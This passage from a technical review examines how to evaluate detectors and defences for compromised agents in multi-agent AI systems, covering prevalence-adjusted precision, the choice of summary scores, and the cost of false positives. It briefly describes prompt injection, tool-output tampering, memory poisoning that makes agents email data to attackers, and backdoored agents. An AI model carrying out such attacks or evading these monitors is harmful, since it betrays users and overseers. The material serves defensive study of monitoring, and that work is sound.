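| DeepSeek V3.1 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 33.1% |
| Claude 4.5 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 4.7% | 93.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 93.5% | 90.0% | 6.3% | 91.9% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 91.1% | 90.5% | 8.8% | 90.8% | 9.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 79.6% | 85.0% | 21.8% | 81.6% | 3.8% |

At 1% prevalence, a detector that had 98% precision in the test would raise mostly false alarms, while one with 100% precision would raise none. Because such a small difference in test precision matters so much, the 100% for Llama 4 deserves suspicion. Sanna collected only 100 benign traces from that model, and a detector with an actual false positive rate of 2% would flag none of them about 13% of the time.

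The recovered rates can also be used to check the published figures. With equal classes, accuracy is the average of recall and 1 − f, which comes to 92.9% over the six models. Sanna reports 90.6%, and rounding can't explain a gap of more than two points. The paper's text has the same conflict. It says that 9.4% of traces are misclassified, 7.0% of backdoors are missed and 7.1% of benign traces are falsely flagged, but the first figure should be the average of the other two. The accuracy and the table may come from different runs. If the accuracy and the 93% recall are both right, the false positive rate is 11.8%, and the deployment would produce about 1,170 false alarms, with a precision of about 7%.

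Rounding matters when precision is close to 100%. With equal classes and a recall of 90%, a precision printed as "99%" is compatible with any false positive rate from about 0.5% to 1.4%, so the number of false alarms could vary about threefold. Reporting counts avoids this problem. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) gives a version of the formula for counts, which multiplies the true positives by the ratio of real to test prevalence and the false positives by the corresponding ratio for benign items, then calculates precision as usual. If the detector in the running example had been tested on 500 compromised and 500 benign agents, it would have produced 450 true and 25 false positives. For a prevalence of 2%, the multipliers are 0.04 and 1.96, which give 18 true and 49 false positives.

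### When nobody knows the prevalence

Sanna's 1% is an assumption, and most operators have to assume a figure too. The usual remedy is to report precision over a range of prevalences. In *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) recommend plotting precision against prevalence, with prevalence on a logarithmic scale so that 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 are both readable. Abbasi and colleagues suggest stating precision at prevalences such as 1% to 10%. That range seems too narrow for a company with thousands of agents and few attacks. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of language models used to look for hidden intentions in other models' output, includes prevalences as low as 0.1%.

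A single number can summarise the curve. Half of all alarms are false when Rπ equals f(1 − π), which happens at the prevalence

π* = f / (R + f)

For the running detector, π* is 0.05 / 0.95, or 5.3%. At any lower prevalence, most of its alarms are false. If the test classes are equal in size, π* is one minus the precision, so a reader can calculate it from the published precision without knowing recall. Sanna's 92.9% gives 7.1%. An operator may not know whether 0.5% or 0.05% of agents are compromised, but can often be confident that the share is below 7.1% and therefore that most alarms will be false.

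The table compares several published detectors on this basis. One result comes from *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026), which tested classifiers that screen prompts for injections. Two others are for AlignmentCheck, the monitor that uses a language model, here Claude Sonnet 5.5, to judge whether each action serves the user. AgentDrift is a collection of synthetic agent sessions.

| Detector | Unit | Half of alarms false at | Precision at 1% | Precision at 0.1% |
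|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Running example | Agent | 5.3% | 15.4% | 1.8% |
| Sanna, average | Session | 7.1% | 11.7% | 1.3% |
| Shire and Kim, best classifier | Prompt | 1.3% | 43% | 7.0% |
| Abbasi and colleagues, logistic regression | Session | 19.9% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo | Session | 4.1% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| AlignmentCheck on AgentDrift | Session | 26.4% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

If 1% of agents were compromised, most of the alarms from each of these detectors would be false. Shire and Kim's classifier would have the smallest share of false alarms. It flags only slightly more than 1% of ordinary benign prompts, but its precision falls from 89.3% when one prompt in ten is an injection to 7.0% when one in a thousand is.

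The two rows for AlignmentCheck point to a weakness in the method, whose formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when prevalence changes. That is reasonable if only the number of attacks changes, but a deployment may also contain different benign work. Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect with their logistic regression, which flags 11.8% of ordinary benign sessions and 38.7% of "hard negatives", which are harmless but difficult to tell from attacks. At a prevalence of 2%, its precision is 11.7% if all the benign sessions are ordinary and 3.9% if all are hard negatives. Results for a range of prevalences therefore need a description of the benign sessions, and preferably a separate false positive rate for each kind.

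A test set should contain enough samples of both classes to estimate R and f precisely, so that precision can be calculated for any prevalence of interest. Brabec and colleagues argue against matching the test set to the expected prevalence, because discarding compromised samples until they are rare leaves too few to measure recall well. Abbasi and colleagues had discarded samples this way in an earlier version of their study, and for one detector at 2% prevalence the uncertainty interval was about two and a half times as wide as with the formula.

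Once a detector is running, its alarms give some information about the real prevalence. If a share a of all agents sets off an alarm, then a = Rπ + f(1 − π), and so

π = (a − f) / (R − f)

In the running example, 6.7% of agents are flagged, so the estimated share of compromised agents is (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. When attacks are rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false positive rate. If the rate on the operator's own agents is 6% instead of 5%, the estimate falls to 0.8%, and if it is 6.7%, the estimate is zero.

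Investigating a random sample of the flagged agents is more reliable, because the share found to be compromised estimates precision without any assumption about prevalence. The estimate is only as good as the investigation, which can miss a backdoor whose trigger has not appeared. It can also go out of date quickly. In a multi-agent system where compromised agents infect others, prevalence may rise from almost zero to a large share of the group within a few rounds of messages, and an alarm that was probably false at the start would then probably be real.

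## How accuracy, F1, AUROC and other summary scores diverge

A summary score combines quantities such as recall, precision and the false positive rate into one number. Common scores combine them so differently that they can rank the same detectors in opposite orders.

### Why a detector that flags nobody can win on accuracy

The detector in the running example is less accurate than flagging no agents (94.9% versus 98%) because it catches 18 compromised agents but wrongly flags 49 benign ones.

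Compared with never raising an alarm, each true positive adds a correct verdict and each false positive removes one. A detector is therefore more accurate than that baseline only if it has more true positives than false positives, which means a precision above 50%. Below a prevalence of 5.3%, most alarms from the detector in the running example are false, so it would be more accurate if it never raised one.

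This happens because accuracy gives a missed compromised agent and a false alarm the same weight. An operator who thought the two errors equally harmful would be right to switch the detector off. Most operators presumably think a miss is much worse, and accuracy doesn't account for that.

### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of compromised and benign agents that the detector gets right:

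balanced accuracy = (R + 1 − f) / 2

With a recall R of 0.90 and a false positive rate f of 0.05, the example detector has a balanced accuracy of (0.90 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.925. A detector that flags every agent or no agents scores 0.5.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision P and recall:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is closer to the smaller of the two than an ordinary average would be. With a precision of 26.9% and a recall of 90%, the ordinary average is 0.584, but F1 is 0.414.

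The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between verdicts and labels, when both are coded as 0 or 1:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) ranges from −1 (every verdict is wrong) to 1 (every verdict is right), and random guessing scores 0 on average. The detector in the running example scores 16,660 / 35,003, or 0.476. If a detector flags no agents, the formula divides zero by zero. Chicco and Jurman (2020) show in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC)* that 0 is a sensible value to use in that case.

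The next table keeps the detector's recall and false positive rate fixed and changes the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Accuracy if nobody is flagged | Balanced accuracy | F1 | MCC |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 92.5% | 50% | 0.925 | 0.923 | 0.851 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 98% | 0.925 | 0.414 | 0.476 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 99.9% | 0.925 | 0.035 | 0.122 |

Only balanced accuracy stays the same. That makes it useful for comparing results from test sets with different proportions of attacks, but it also means the score doesn't reflect precision. A detector with 85% recall and no false positives has a balanced accuracy of 0.925, and so does one with perfect recall and a 15% false positive rate. At 2% prevalence, all of the first detector's alarms are real, compared with 12% of the second's.

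F1 falls with prevalence because precision does. MCC falls more slowly, and rewriting it shows why. For a detector that does better than chance,

MCC = √((R − f) × (P + N − 1))

where N is the share of passed agents that are benign. The first factor doesn't depend on prevalence. When compromised agents are rare, N is close to 1, so the second factor is roughly the precision, and MCC falls roughly with its square root.

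F1 also leaves out true negatives. Suppose a detector produces the same 18 true positives, 2 false negatives and 49 false positives as the one in the running example, but on a test with 98 benign agents instead of 980. Its false positive rate is 50% instead of 5%. F1 is still 0.414, while balanced accuracy drops to 0.70 and MCC to 0.30.

### Six detectors and two trivial rules

Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested six detectors on their 2,082 runs, of which 428 count as unsafe because the hidden program executed. The table also includes two trivial rules for comparison. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

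| Detector | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | FPR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient boosting, ten features | 88.5% | 73.2% | 70.1% | 0.714 | 7% | 0.82 |
| Random forest, ten features | 87.9% | 74.0% | 64.2% | 0.686 | 6% | 0.79 |
| *Always answers "safe"* | 79.4% | undefined | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0.50 |
| Random forest, no length features | 78.1% | 32.4% | 7.2% | 0.116 | 4% | 0.52 |
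| Qwen2.5 7B, zero-shot | 75.6% | 5.6% | 1.2% | 0.019 | 5% | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, zero-shot | 40.3% | 18.6% | 56.3% | 0.280 | 64% | 0.46 |
| AgentDoG | 25.9% | 20.9% | 93.2% | 0.341 | 91% | 0.51 |
| *Flags every run* | 20.6% | 20.6% | 100% | 0.341 | 100% | 0.50 |

Only the top two detectors are more accurate than always answering "safe". Both combine many small decision trees and use simple statistics of the log, especially the length of the tool outputs, which the encrypted fragments increase. When the researchers removed the two length features, the random forest's recall fell from 64.2% to 7.2%, but its accuracy fell by only ten points, to 78.1%, which might look like a modest loss on its own.

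"Zero-shot" means that a general language model was asked to label the log without any training for the task. Qwen caught about 5 of the 428 attacks and raised about 84 false alarms. Its 75.6% accuracy comes almost entirely from safe runs that it correctly labeled as safe.

AgentDoG, a model trained to recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, has the opposite problem to Qwen. It flags 91.8% of all runs, so its flags carry almost no information despite a recall of 93.2%. Unlike Qwen's failure, this one is visible in the accuracy score. The agents in these runs behave normally, so the detector has no unsafe behaviour to recognise.

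AgentDoG's F1 is only informative when compared with the score of a trivial rule. Flagging every case gives an F1 of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of positive cases in the test set. In AgentDoG's test, this rule scores 0.341, the same as AgentDoG. It would score 0.667 on a test set with equal classes and 0.92 on one with 86% attacks, the highest share in the test sets that Abbasi and colleagues audited.

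### The case for the Matthews coefficient, and the replies

Chicco and Jurman argue that the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace both accuracy and F1, because it is high only if a classifier does well on both classes. In their example, a classifier tested on 91 sick and 9 healthy people labels 90 of the sick and all 9 of the healthy as sick. Its accuracy is 0.90 and its F1 is 0.95, even though it recognises none of the healthy people, while its MCC is −0.03.

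This is a good argument against F1 on test sets made up mostly of attacks, but it is weaker when compromised agents are rare. F1 misleads in two of their six worked cases, and positives make up at least half of the data in both. In a case with 11 positives and 89 negatives, where the classifier finds only 2 of the positives, F1 is 0.29 and MCC is 0.31, so either score would reveal the problem.

*On the performance of Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) for imbalanced dataset* (2020) argues that MCC is unsuitable for imbalanced data because it deteriorates seriously when one class is rare, as in the running detector's fall from 0.851 to 0.476. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the score, since the detector's alarms really are less trustworthy at 2% prevalence. But it does mean that MCC values from tests with different prevalences aren't comparable. *ESR Essentials*, guidance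 for medical imaging, recommends MCC for imbalanced data and warns that precision, accuracy and F1 depend on prevalence, but MCC depends on it too.

MCC can also be unstable. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) attributes this to MCC's dependence on a threshold when classes are extremely unequal. With one compromised agent among 1,000, a detector that catches it and raises no false alarms has an MCC of 1, but one false alarm lowers that to 0.71.

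Label errors can also raise or lower MCC. In *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, Foody (2023) simulates a classifier with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate on 1,000 cases, 100 of them positive. With correct labels, its MCC is 0.41. If 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the classifier's errors, the counts give an apparent MCC of 0.26. If the mislabeled 10% are instead cases the classifier also gets wrong, the apparent MCC is 0.73. With 30% of labels wrong in this way, a simulated classifier no better than a coin toss reaches an apparent MCC of up to 0.65.

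Errors of this second kind seem likely when the same language model labels the test runs and acts as the detector. Foody finds that bad labels also distort recall, precision and F1, so the result is a reason to check the labels rather than to prefer another score. But it does show that a high MCC does not guarantee a good classifier.

*The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC* (Chicco and Jurman, 2023) proposes MCC as the standard metric for any two-class problem. ROC AUC, also known as AUROC, serves a different purpose, because it describes a detector before anyone has chosen a threshold.

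### Drawing the two curves

To draw either curve, an evaluator sorts the agents by score, highest first, and lowers the threshold past one agent at a time. Suppose two of ten agents are compromised, and the detector ranks them second and fifth:

| Threshold just below | This agent is | FPR | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1st agent | Benign | 12.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2nd agent | Compromised | 12.5% | 50% | 50% |
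| 3rd agent | Benign | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 4th agent | Benign | 37.5% | 50% | 25% |
| 5th agent | Compromised | 37.5% | 100% | 40% |
| 10th agent | Benign | 100% | 100% | 20% |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate. It starts at zero on both axes and, as the threshold falls, moves up each time the threshold passes a compromised agent and right each time it passes a benign one. AUROC is the area under this curve, which is 0.75 in this example.

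That area is also the probability that a random compromised agent scores higher than a random benign one. The two compromised and eight benign agents form 16 pairs. The compromised agent in second place scores higher than seven of the benign agents, and the one in fifth place scores higher than five, so 12 of the 16 pairs are in the right order.

The precision–recall curve plots precision against recall. It falls when the threshold passes a benign agent and usually rises when it passes a compromised one. A common way to calculate the area under the curve is to average the precision at each compromised agent, which gives (50% + 40%) / 2, or 0.45. Joining distant points with straight lines instead can greatly overstate the area. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) gives an example in which straight lines produce an area of 0.50 and the correct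 method produces 0.031.

If we now replace each benign agent with ten that have practically the same score, prevalence falls from 20% to 2.4%. Recall and false positive rate at each compromised agent's score stay the same, so AUROC is still 0.75. But precision at those two scores drops to 1 in 11 and 2 in 32, and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.45 to 0.08.

Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but their area under the precision–recall curve equals the prevalence. A precision–recall area of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a test set with equal classes, but 50 times the chance level if one agent in a hundred is compromised.

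### How a high AUROC can coexist with low precision

The running detector has so far had only one threshold. Suppose its scores follow two bell curves of the same width, one for benign agents and one for compromised ones. For recall to be 90% at a false positive rate of 5%, the centres have to be 2.93 standard deviations apart, which makes AUROC 0.98. The table shows three thresholds for this detector:

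| Recall | FPR | Precision at 2% prevalence | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99% | 27% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 5% | 26.9% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.17% | 86% | 23% |

All six precisions come from a detector with an AUROC of 0.98. Even if only a small share of benign agents are ranked too high, they can outnumber the compromised agents near the top of the list.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, found the same pattern in real data. They tested five programs that search for genes of a certain type, on a set with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the highest AUROC, 0.886, had an area under the precision–recall curve of only 0.054. Another had an AUROC of 0.772 but an area of 0.106, so an evaluator's choice of program would have depended on which score they used.

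A detector can also have a high AUROC but a badly placed threshold. Fernandez Arias and colleagues tested detectors on 300 runs of new tasks. A fine-tuned language model ranked the runs slightly better than gradient boosting did, with an AUROC of 0.988 against 0.983, but its threshold gave a lower F1, 0.849 against 0.891.

### The dispute over rare positives

Many textbooks and papers recommend the precision–recall curve over the ROC curve when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich gave an early version of the argument, which is that when there are very many benign cases, a large increase in false positives barely changes the false positive rate, so an ROC curve can look nearly perfect while precision is poor. Saito and Rehmsmeier illustrate this with a point at a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, this point gives 160 false positives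 and a precision of about 75%. With the same 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives, it gives 1,600 false positives and a precision of about 25%.

Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, dispute the claim that AUROC is inflated when positives are rare. In their simulations, AUROC stays the same whether positives make up 1% or 50% of the data. Anyone who knows the prevalence can calculate precision from a point on the ROC curve. For example, one point in their simulations corresponds to a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99 negatives per positive. They also show that subtracting the random baseline from the area under the precision–recall curve, or dividing the area by that baseline, doesn't make results from different prevalences comparable.

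The two sides agree on the mathematics. Davis and Goadrich proved that, for a given test set, a detector's ROC and precision–recall curves contain the same confusion matrices, except where recall is zero. One detector's ROC curve lies above another's at every point exactly when its precision–recall curve does. Choosing between the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision–recall curve can therefore change how two detectors rank only when their curves cross.

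When two ROC curves cross, AUROC and the area under the precision–recall curve can favor different rankings. Davis and Goadrich constructed two rankings of 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The first has an AUROC of 0.813 and the second 0.875, but their areas under the precision–recall curve are 0.514 and 0.038. The first ranking puts more than half of the positives near the top but does worse than the second on the rest.

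McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain what separates the two areas. Set the threshold t at the score of each compromised agent in turn, and let f(t) be the false positive rate there and a(t) the share of all agents flagged. Then

AUROC = 1 − average of f(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of f(t) / a(t)

where AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. Dividing by a(t) gives false positives more weight when the detector has flagged few agents, so errors near the top of the list count for more.

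In the ten-agent example, swapping the agents in first and second place, so that a compromised one comes first, raises AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81. Swapping those in fourth and fifth place raises AUROC by the same amount. However, the first swap raises AUPRC from 0.45 to 0.70, while the second raises it only to 0.50.

McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between AUROC and AUPRC should depend on which errors matter, regardless of prevalence. They recommend AUROC when it is not yet known how the detector will be used or when misses are especially harmful, and AUPRC when false positives do much more harm than misses. In a search of more than 1.5 million papers, they found 424 claiming that AUPRC is better for imbalanced data, 167 of which gave no source. The most cited source for the claim was Davis and Goadrich, who recommend the precision-recall curve but never say that the area under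 it is the better score.

They also warn that AUPRC can favour groups with a higher prevalence. If attackers often compromise customer-facing agents and rarely compromise internal ones, a developer who picks detectors by AUPRC may end up with one that improves mainly on the customer-facing agents. In a simulation of two groups with prevalences of 5% and 1%, one method of optimising AUPRC worsened the ranking within the lower-prevalence group. Their results on real data were mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when the prevalences differed more.

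The dispute continues in newer work. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026) still says AUROC can be deceptive when classes are severely imbalanced. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compares methods for predicting missing connections in networks, using ten negatives per positive. AUROC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently on many datasets, and the paper recommends AUPRC.

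Much of the disagreement comes from using one number for two purposes. Saito and Rehmsmeier want readers to see how a classifier will perform on a given population, and they are right that AUROC is not informative enough for that. McDermott and colleagues are mainly concerned with choosing between models, and the rarity of positives alone is a poor reason to prefer AUPRC for that. By their criterion, false alarms may do enough harm to justify AUPRC if a defence isolates every agent it flags, but AUROC is the better choice if one missed agent can infect a whole group.

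AUROC includes thresholds at which the defence would isolate half of the benign agents, which no operator would choose. Richardson and colleagues suggest a partial AUROC that stops at a maximum false positive rate, such as 10%, and remains independent of prevalence. The limit should be much lower when compromised agents are rare, because at 2% prevalence a false positive rate of 10% keeps precision below 17% even with perfect recall.

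### What each score can support

| Score | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The share of right verdicts at the test's prevalence | That the detector catches any compromised agents |
| Balanced accuracy | Comparisons between tests with different prevalences | Any estimate of precision |
| F1 | Comparisons on one test set, alongside the score for flagging everything | A false positive rate, or comparisons across prevalences |
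| MCC | That verdicts agree with the labels better than chance | Comparisons across prevalences, or any conclusion if the labels are poor |
| AUROC | How well the scores rank agents, at any prevalence | Precision, or performance at the threshold in use |
| AUPRC | Comparisons on one test set when the highest-scoring agents matter most | Comparisons across prevalences, or that the detector finds nearly every compromised agent |

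A single score can't reveal the recall and false positive rate behind it. F1 treats precision and recall alike, so the running detector's 0.414 would also fit a detector with a precision of 90% and a recall of 27%. Two scores are sometimes enough. If an evaluation reports accuracy and F1 at the same threshold, together with the size of each class, accuracy gives the total number of errors E, and

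TP = F1 × E / (2 × (1 − F1))

In the running example, 20 of the 1,000 agents are compromised. An accuracy of 94.9% means the detector made 51 errors, and combining that with an F1 of 0.414 gives 18 true positives. The detector therefore missed two compromised agents and raised 49 false alarms.

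## What false positives cost when the defence acts

The 49 false positives in the running example could take up a few seconds of computing or halt the work of 49 agents, depending on what the defence does to the agents it flags. Precision, recall and the false positive rate are the same in both cases. To measure their effect, an evaluator has to run the whole system with the defence acting on its alarms and record what happens to the agents' work.

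### What each action does to a benign agent

| Action | Cost if the agent was benign | Can the operator undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ask a human | The task waits and a reviewer spends time on it | Yes, apart from the delay |
| Drop a message or tool output | The recipient works without information it needed | Usually, if the defence keeps a copy and the recipient can still use it |
| Stop the task | The user gets no result, and some steps may be half finished | The task can restart, but earlier steps may be permanent |
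| Cut the agent's links | The other agents lose its contributions | The links can come back, but not the rounds it missed |
| Replace or reset the agent | The agent loses its memory and unfinished work | Only from a saved copy |
| Correct its output | A right answer may become a wrong one | Only if nothing has yet used the new output |

Liu's counts of blocked tasks are an estimate of the work lost when a defence stops tasks or drops outputs. If a human reviewer instead takes five minutes to check each of the 67 alarms in the running example, the review takes about five and a half hours, four of them spent on benign agents.

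Cutting links can affect far more agents than the defence flags. If the 1,000 agents work in 200 teams of five and the defence isolates every flagged agent, a false positive rate of 5% per agent disrupts about 44 teams (22%) by removing at least one benign member from each.

Some defences choose the action according to how suspicious an agent looks. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (Hu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adapts one such defence, T-Guard, to a film recommender made up of user and item agents. T-Guard bars the most suspicious agents from all memory updates, blocks one type of update for less suspicious ones and leaves the rest alone. A single false positive rate would not distinguish between the two restrictions, so an evaluator should count false positives separately for each. Hu and colleagues measured how far T-Guard and three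 other defences reduced the spread of attacks, but not the defences' effect on recommendation quality, which they list as a limitation.

### AcMAS, which corrects agents instead of isolating them

AcMAS is the activation-based defence of Xu and colleagues. When it flags an agent, it makes the agent generate its response again while shifting the activations towards the benign prototype:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h), with λ = (δ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12)

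Here h is the agent's activation, μ is the prototype, δ is the distance between them, 0.12 is the detection threshold, and λ stays between 0 and 1. At a distance of 0.14, the correction moves the activation 9% of the way to the prototype. A benign agent just over the threshold therefore gets a mild correction, whereas isolation would treat it like the most obvious attacker. Each correction takes 185 milliseconds, so correcting all 49 benign agents in the running example would take about nine seconds of computing time.

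Xu and colleagues tested AcMAS against three types of attack. Stealthy prompt injections gave agents plausible but misleading text while they answered commonsense questions from the CSQA dataset or solved arithmetic problems from GSM8K. Tool attacks altered the outputs of tools in the InjecAgent benchmark. Memory attacks planted false facts in PoisonRAG and in HotPotQA, whose questions require information from several documents. The agents worked in shared rounds in synchronous tests and whenever they each had a task in asynchronous ones.

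The baselines were G-Safeguard, which is the graph-based detector of Wang and colleagues, and three other graph methods. BlindGuard learns to spot anomalies without labelled attacks, while PERM and TAM are general methods for finding unusual nodes in a graph. The table averages the published results over the five datasets:

| Detector | Precision, synchronous | Recall, synchronous | FPR, synchronous | Precision, asynchronous | Recall, asynchronous | FPR, asynchronous |
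|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AcMAS | 95% | 94% | 5% | 94% | 93% | 6% |
| G-Safeguard | 69% | 80% | 23% | 39% | 51% | 48% |
| BlindGuard | 52% | 61% | 33% | 29% | 39% | 55% |
| PERM | 38% | 48% | 46% | 26% | 35% | 56% |
| TAM | 28% | 37% | 58% | 18% | 26% | 70% |

In the asynchronous tests, BlindGuard, PERM and TAM flagged a larger share of the benign agents than of the compromised ones. Isolating the flagged agents would have raised the proportion of compromised agents among those left.

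The averages also hide large differences between runs. On CSQA, G-Safeguard's synchronous false positive rate was 20% with a standard deviation of 33 points. Since a rate can't be negative, some runs must have had far more false positives than the average suggests. AcMAS varied by only two or three points. (Its precision looks slightly too high. Even with 40% of agents compromised, the most in these tests, its recall and false positive rate would give about 93%.)

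Two further measures are the task completion rate, which is the share of tasks for which the system produces a final output, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve their aim.

| Defence | Action | Completion, average | Attack success, average | Completion, HotPotQA | Attack success, HotPotQA |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | Not reported | 88% | Not reported | 88% |
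| G-Safeguard | Isolates | 83% | 13% | 68% | 15% |
| BlindGuard | Isolates | 78% | 22% | 66% | 33% |
| AcMAS | Corrects | 98% | 3% | 96% | 5% |

AcMAS differs from the other two in both its detector and its action, so this table can't show which of them made the difference. Xu and colleagues separated them in another HotPotQA test, in which AcMAS kept its detector but isolated the agents it flagged instead of correcting them. The detector's precision was 0.96 and its recall 0.95. Completion fell from 0.98 to 0.68, and attack success rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Attack success may have risen because isolated agents, unlike corrected ones, can't supply accurate information to counter the attackers the detector missed.

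On HotPotQA, G-Safeguard had exactly the same completion (0.68) and attack success (0.15), though its precision was only 0.67 and its recall 0.79. Unless the match is a coincidence or an error, it suggests that a much better detector brought no benefit once the defence removed the flagged agents.

### Why the fall in completion doesn't measure false positives

AcMAS had a precision of 0.96, so 24 of every 25 agents it isolated were compromised. Most of the drop in task completion must therefore have come from correct alarms. The HotPotQA system divides its work among five specialist agents, which identify entities, retrieve documents, select evidence, reason about it and write the answer. If one is isolated, the others may be unable to finish, whether or not it was compromised.

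Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a question about J. R. R. Tolkien's birthplace. An attacker has planted a false answer, England, in the retrieval agent's memory. The defence identifies and isolates this agent, which leaves the reasoning agent with no birthplace to use, so the question goes unanswered. The evaluation records a failed task even though the detection was correct.

Completion also ignores whether the answer is right. An attacked system that confidently returns wrong answers can have a completion rate of 100%. The paper's appendix therefore reports the share of right answers as well:

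| Condition | CSQA | GSM8K | HotPotQA (exact match) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No attack, no defence | 98.9% | 82.8% | 62.1% |
| Attack, no defence | 16.1% | 9.0% | 4.4% |
| Attack, G-Safeguard | 78.9% | 63.9% | 35.5% |
| Attack, BlindGuard | 73.5% | 58.1% | 33.2% |
| Attack, AcMAS | 98.6% | 81.3% | 61.9% |
| No attack, any defence | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

On GSM8K, G-Safeguard's system completed 90% of the tasks but got 63.9% right. Accuracy is much more informative than completion, but it still combines the effects of missed attacks, correct isolations and false positives. The missing last row would show the effect of false positives separately, because every alarm is false when there is no attacker.

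A rough calculation suggests that false positives could make many tasks fail with no attacker present. If each of five benign agents has a 5% chance of setting off an alarm, and the defence isolates any agent that does, a single round of checks isolates at least one of them in 23% of runs. Those runs fail if the task needs every agent. In a test of AcMAS with a prototype built from CSQA agents, the detector flagged every benign agent on InjecAgent, so isolating all the flagged agents would have shut the system down.

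### Running the system without an attacker

An evaluator can measure the harm from false positives by running the same tasks without an attacker, once with the defence off and once with it on, and comparing how many are finished correctly. This difference should be reported with the attack success rate, because a defence that stops every task would also reduce attack success to zero.

Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues (2026) report both in *HARP*. They built a simulated financial service with seven specialist agents and ran 100 queries in each of twelve attack scenarios. Half of the queries triggered the attack. Their "benign utility" is the share of the other queries that the system handled without a false positive, so it equals 100% minus the false positive rate.

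The table averages the published results over four types of attack, from one compromised specialist to attacks with a delayed trigger. LlamaFirewall and ToolSafe are existing guards. IntegrityGuard, which Rahman and colleagues designed, uses a language model to check each specialist's tool use against its final output, and replaces an unsafe output with a blocking message. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows what the attack success rate would be if a defence blocked attacks only as often as it blocks benign queries.

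| Defence | Attack success | Benign queries passed | Attack success with random blocking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 64% | 99% | – |
| ToolSafe | 61% | 93% | 61% |
| LlamaFirewall | 42% | 73% | 48% |
| IntegrityGuard | 13% | 71% | 46% |

LlamaFirewall lowers attack success by 22 points, but blocking the same share of queries at random would lower it by 16. ToolSafe does no better than random blocking. IntegrityGuard clearly recognises attacks, though it also blocks more than a quarter of benign queries. When the attacker lowered a risk rating, LlamaFirewall did better than IntegrityGuard, letting 36% of attacks succeed instead of 50% and passing 76% of benign queries instead of 56%.

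Speed can mislead in the same way as attack success. Runs with IntegrityGuard used 41% more tokens than undefended ones but took 23% less time, probably because blocked requests ended early.

### A detector that flags ordinary use of memory

Attack-free runs are only useful if they include benign work that looks like an attack. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, studied attacks that plant a false instruction in an agent's memory so that it later emails information to the attacker. If the agent has to look up the instruction with a tool, its log shows it recalling a memory and then sending a message, and the detector learned to recognise this sequence.

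In an earlier test, where the negative examples were sessions in which an attacker had poisoned the memory but the attack had failed, the detector's false positive rate was 10.3%. Leong then collected 4,360 sessions without any attack, in which agents used stored facts such as meeting times and deadlines to write emails to their team. The detector flagged all 1,713 sessions in which the agent recalled a memory before sending a message and none of the other 2,647, for an overall false positive rate of 39%.

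The false positive rate depended mainly on how often agents consulted their memory. In the main experiment, with 13 language models, it was 24.7% when recall was optional and 57.6% when the instructions required it. It ranged from 76% to 100% for models that usually checked their memory before writing, and was zero for several that didn't. Blocking every flagged session would therefore disrupt agents that check their memory before writing the most, a habit their operators presumably want.

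The detector still produces many false positives when alarms are limited to messages sent outside the company. This limit would have removed every false positive in the first set of sessions, because all of those emails were internal. Leong therefore ran 200 more sessions in which the agent had a legitimate reason to write to a client, vendor or auditor. The agents sent 129 such emails, and the combined rule flagged 58 of them, or 45%. Leong advises against using the detector to block messages automatically, and withdrew an earlier recommendation to use it as a first filter before a check of the recipient.

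### When a defence makes agents less cooperative

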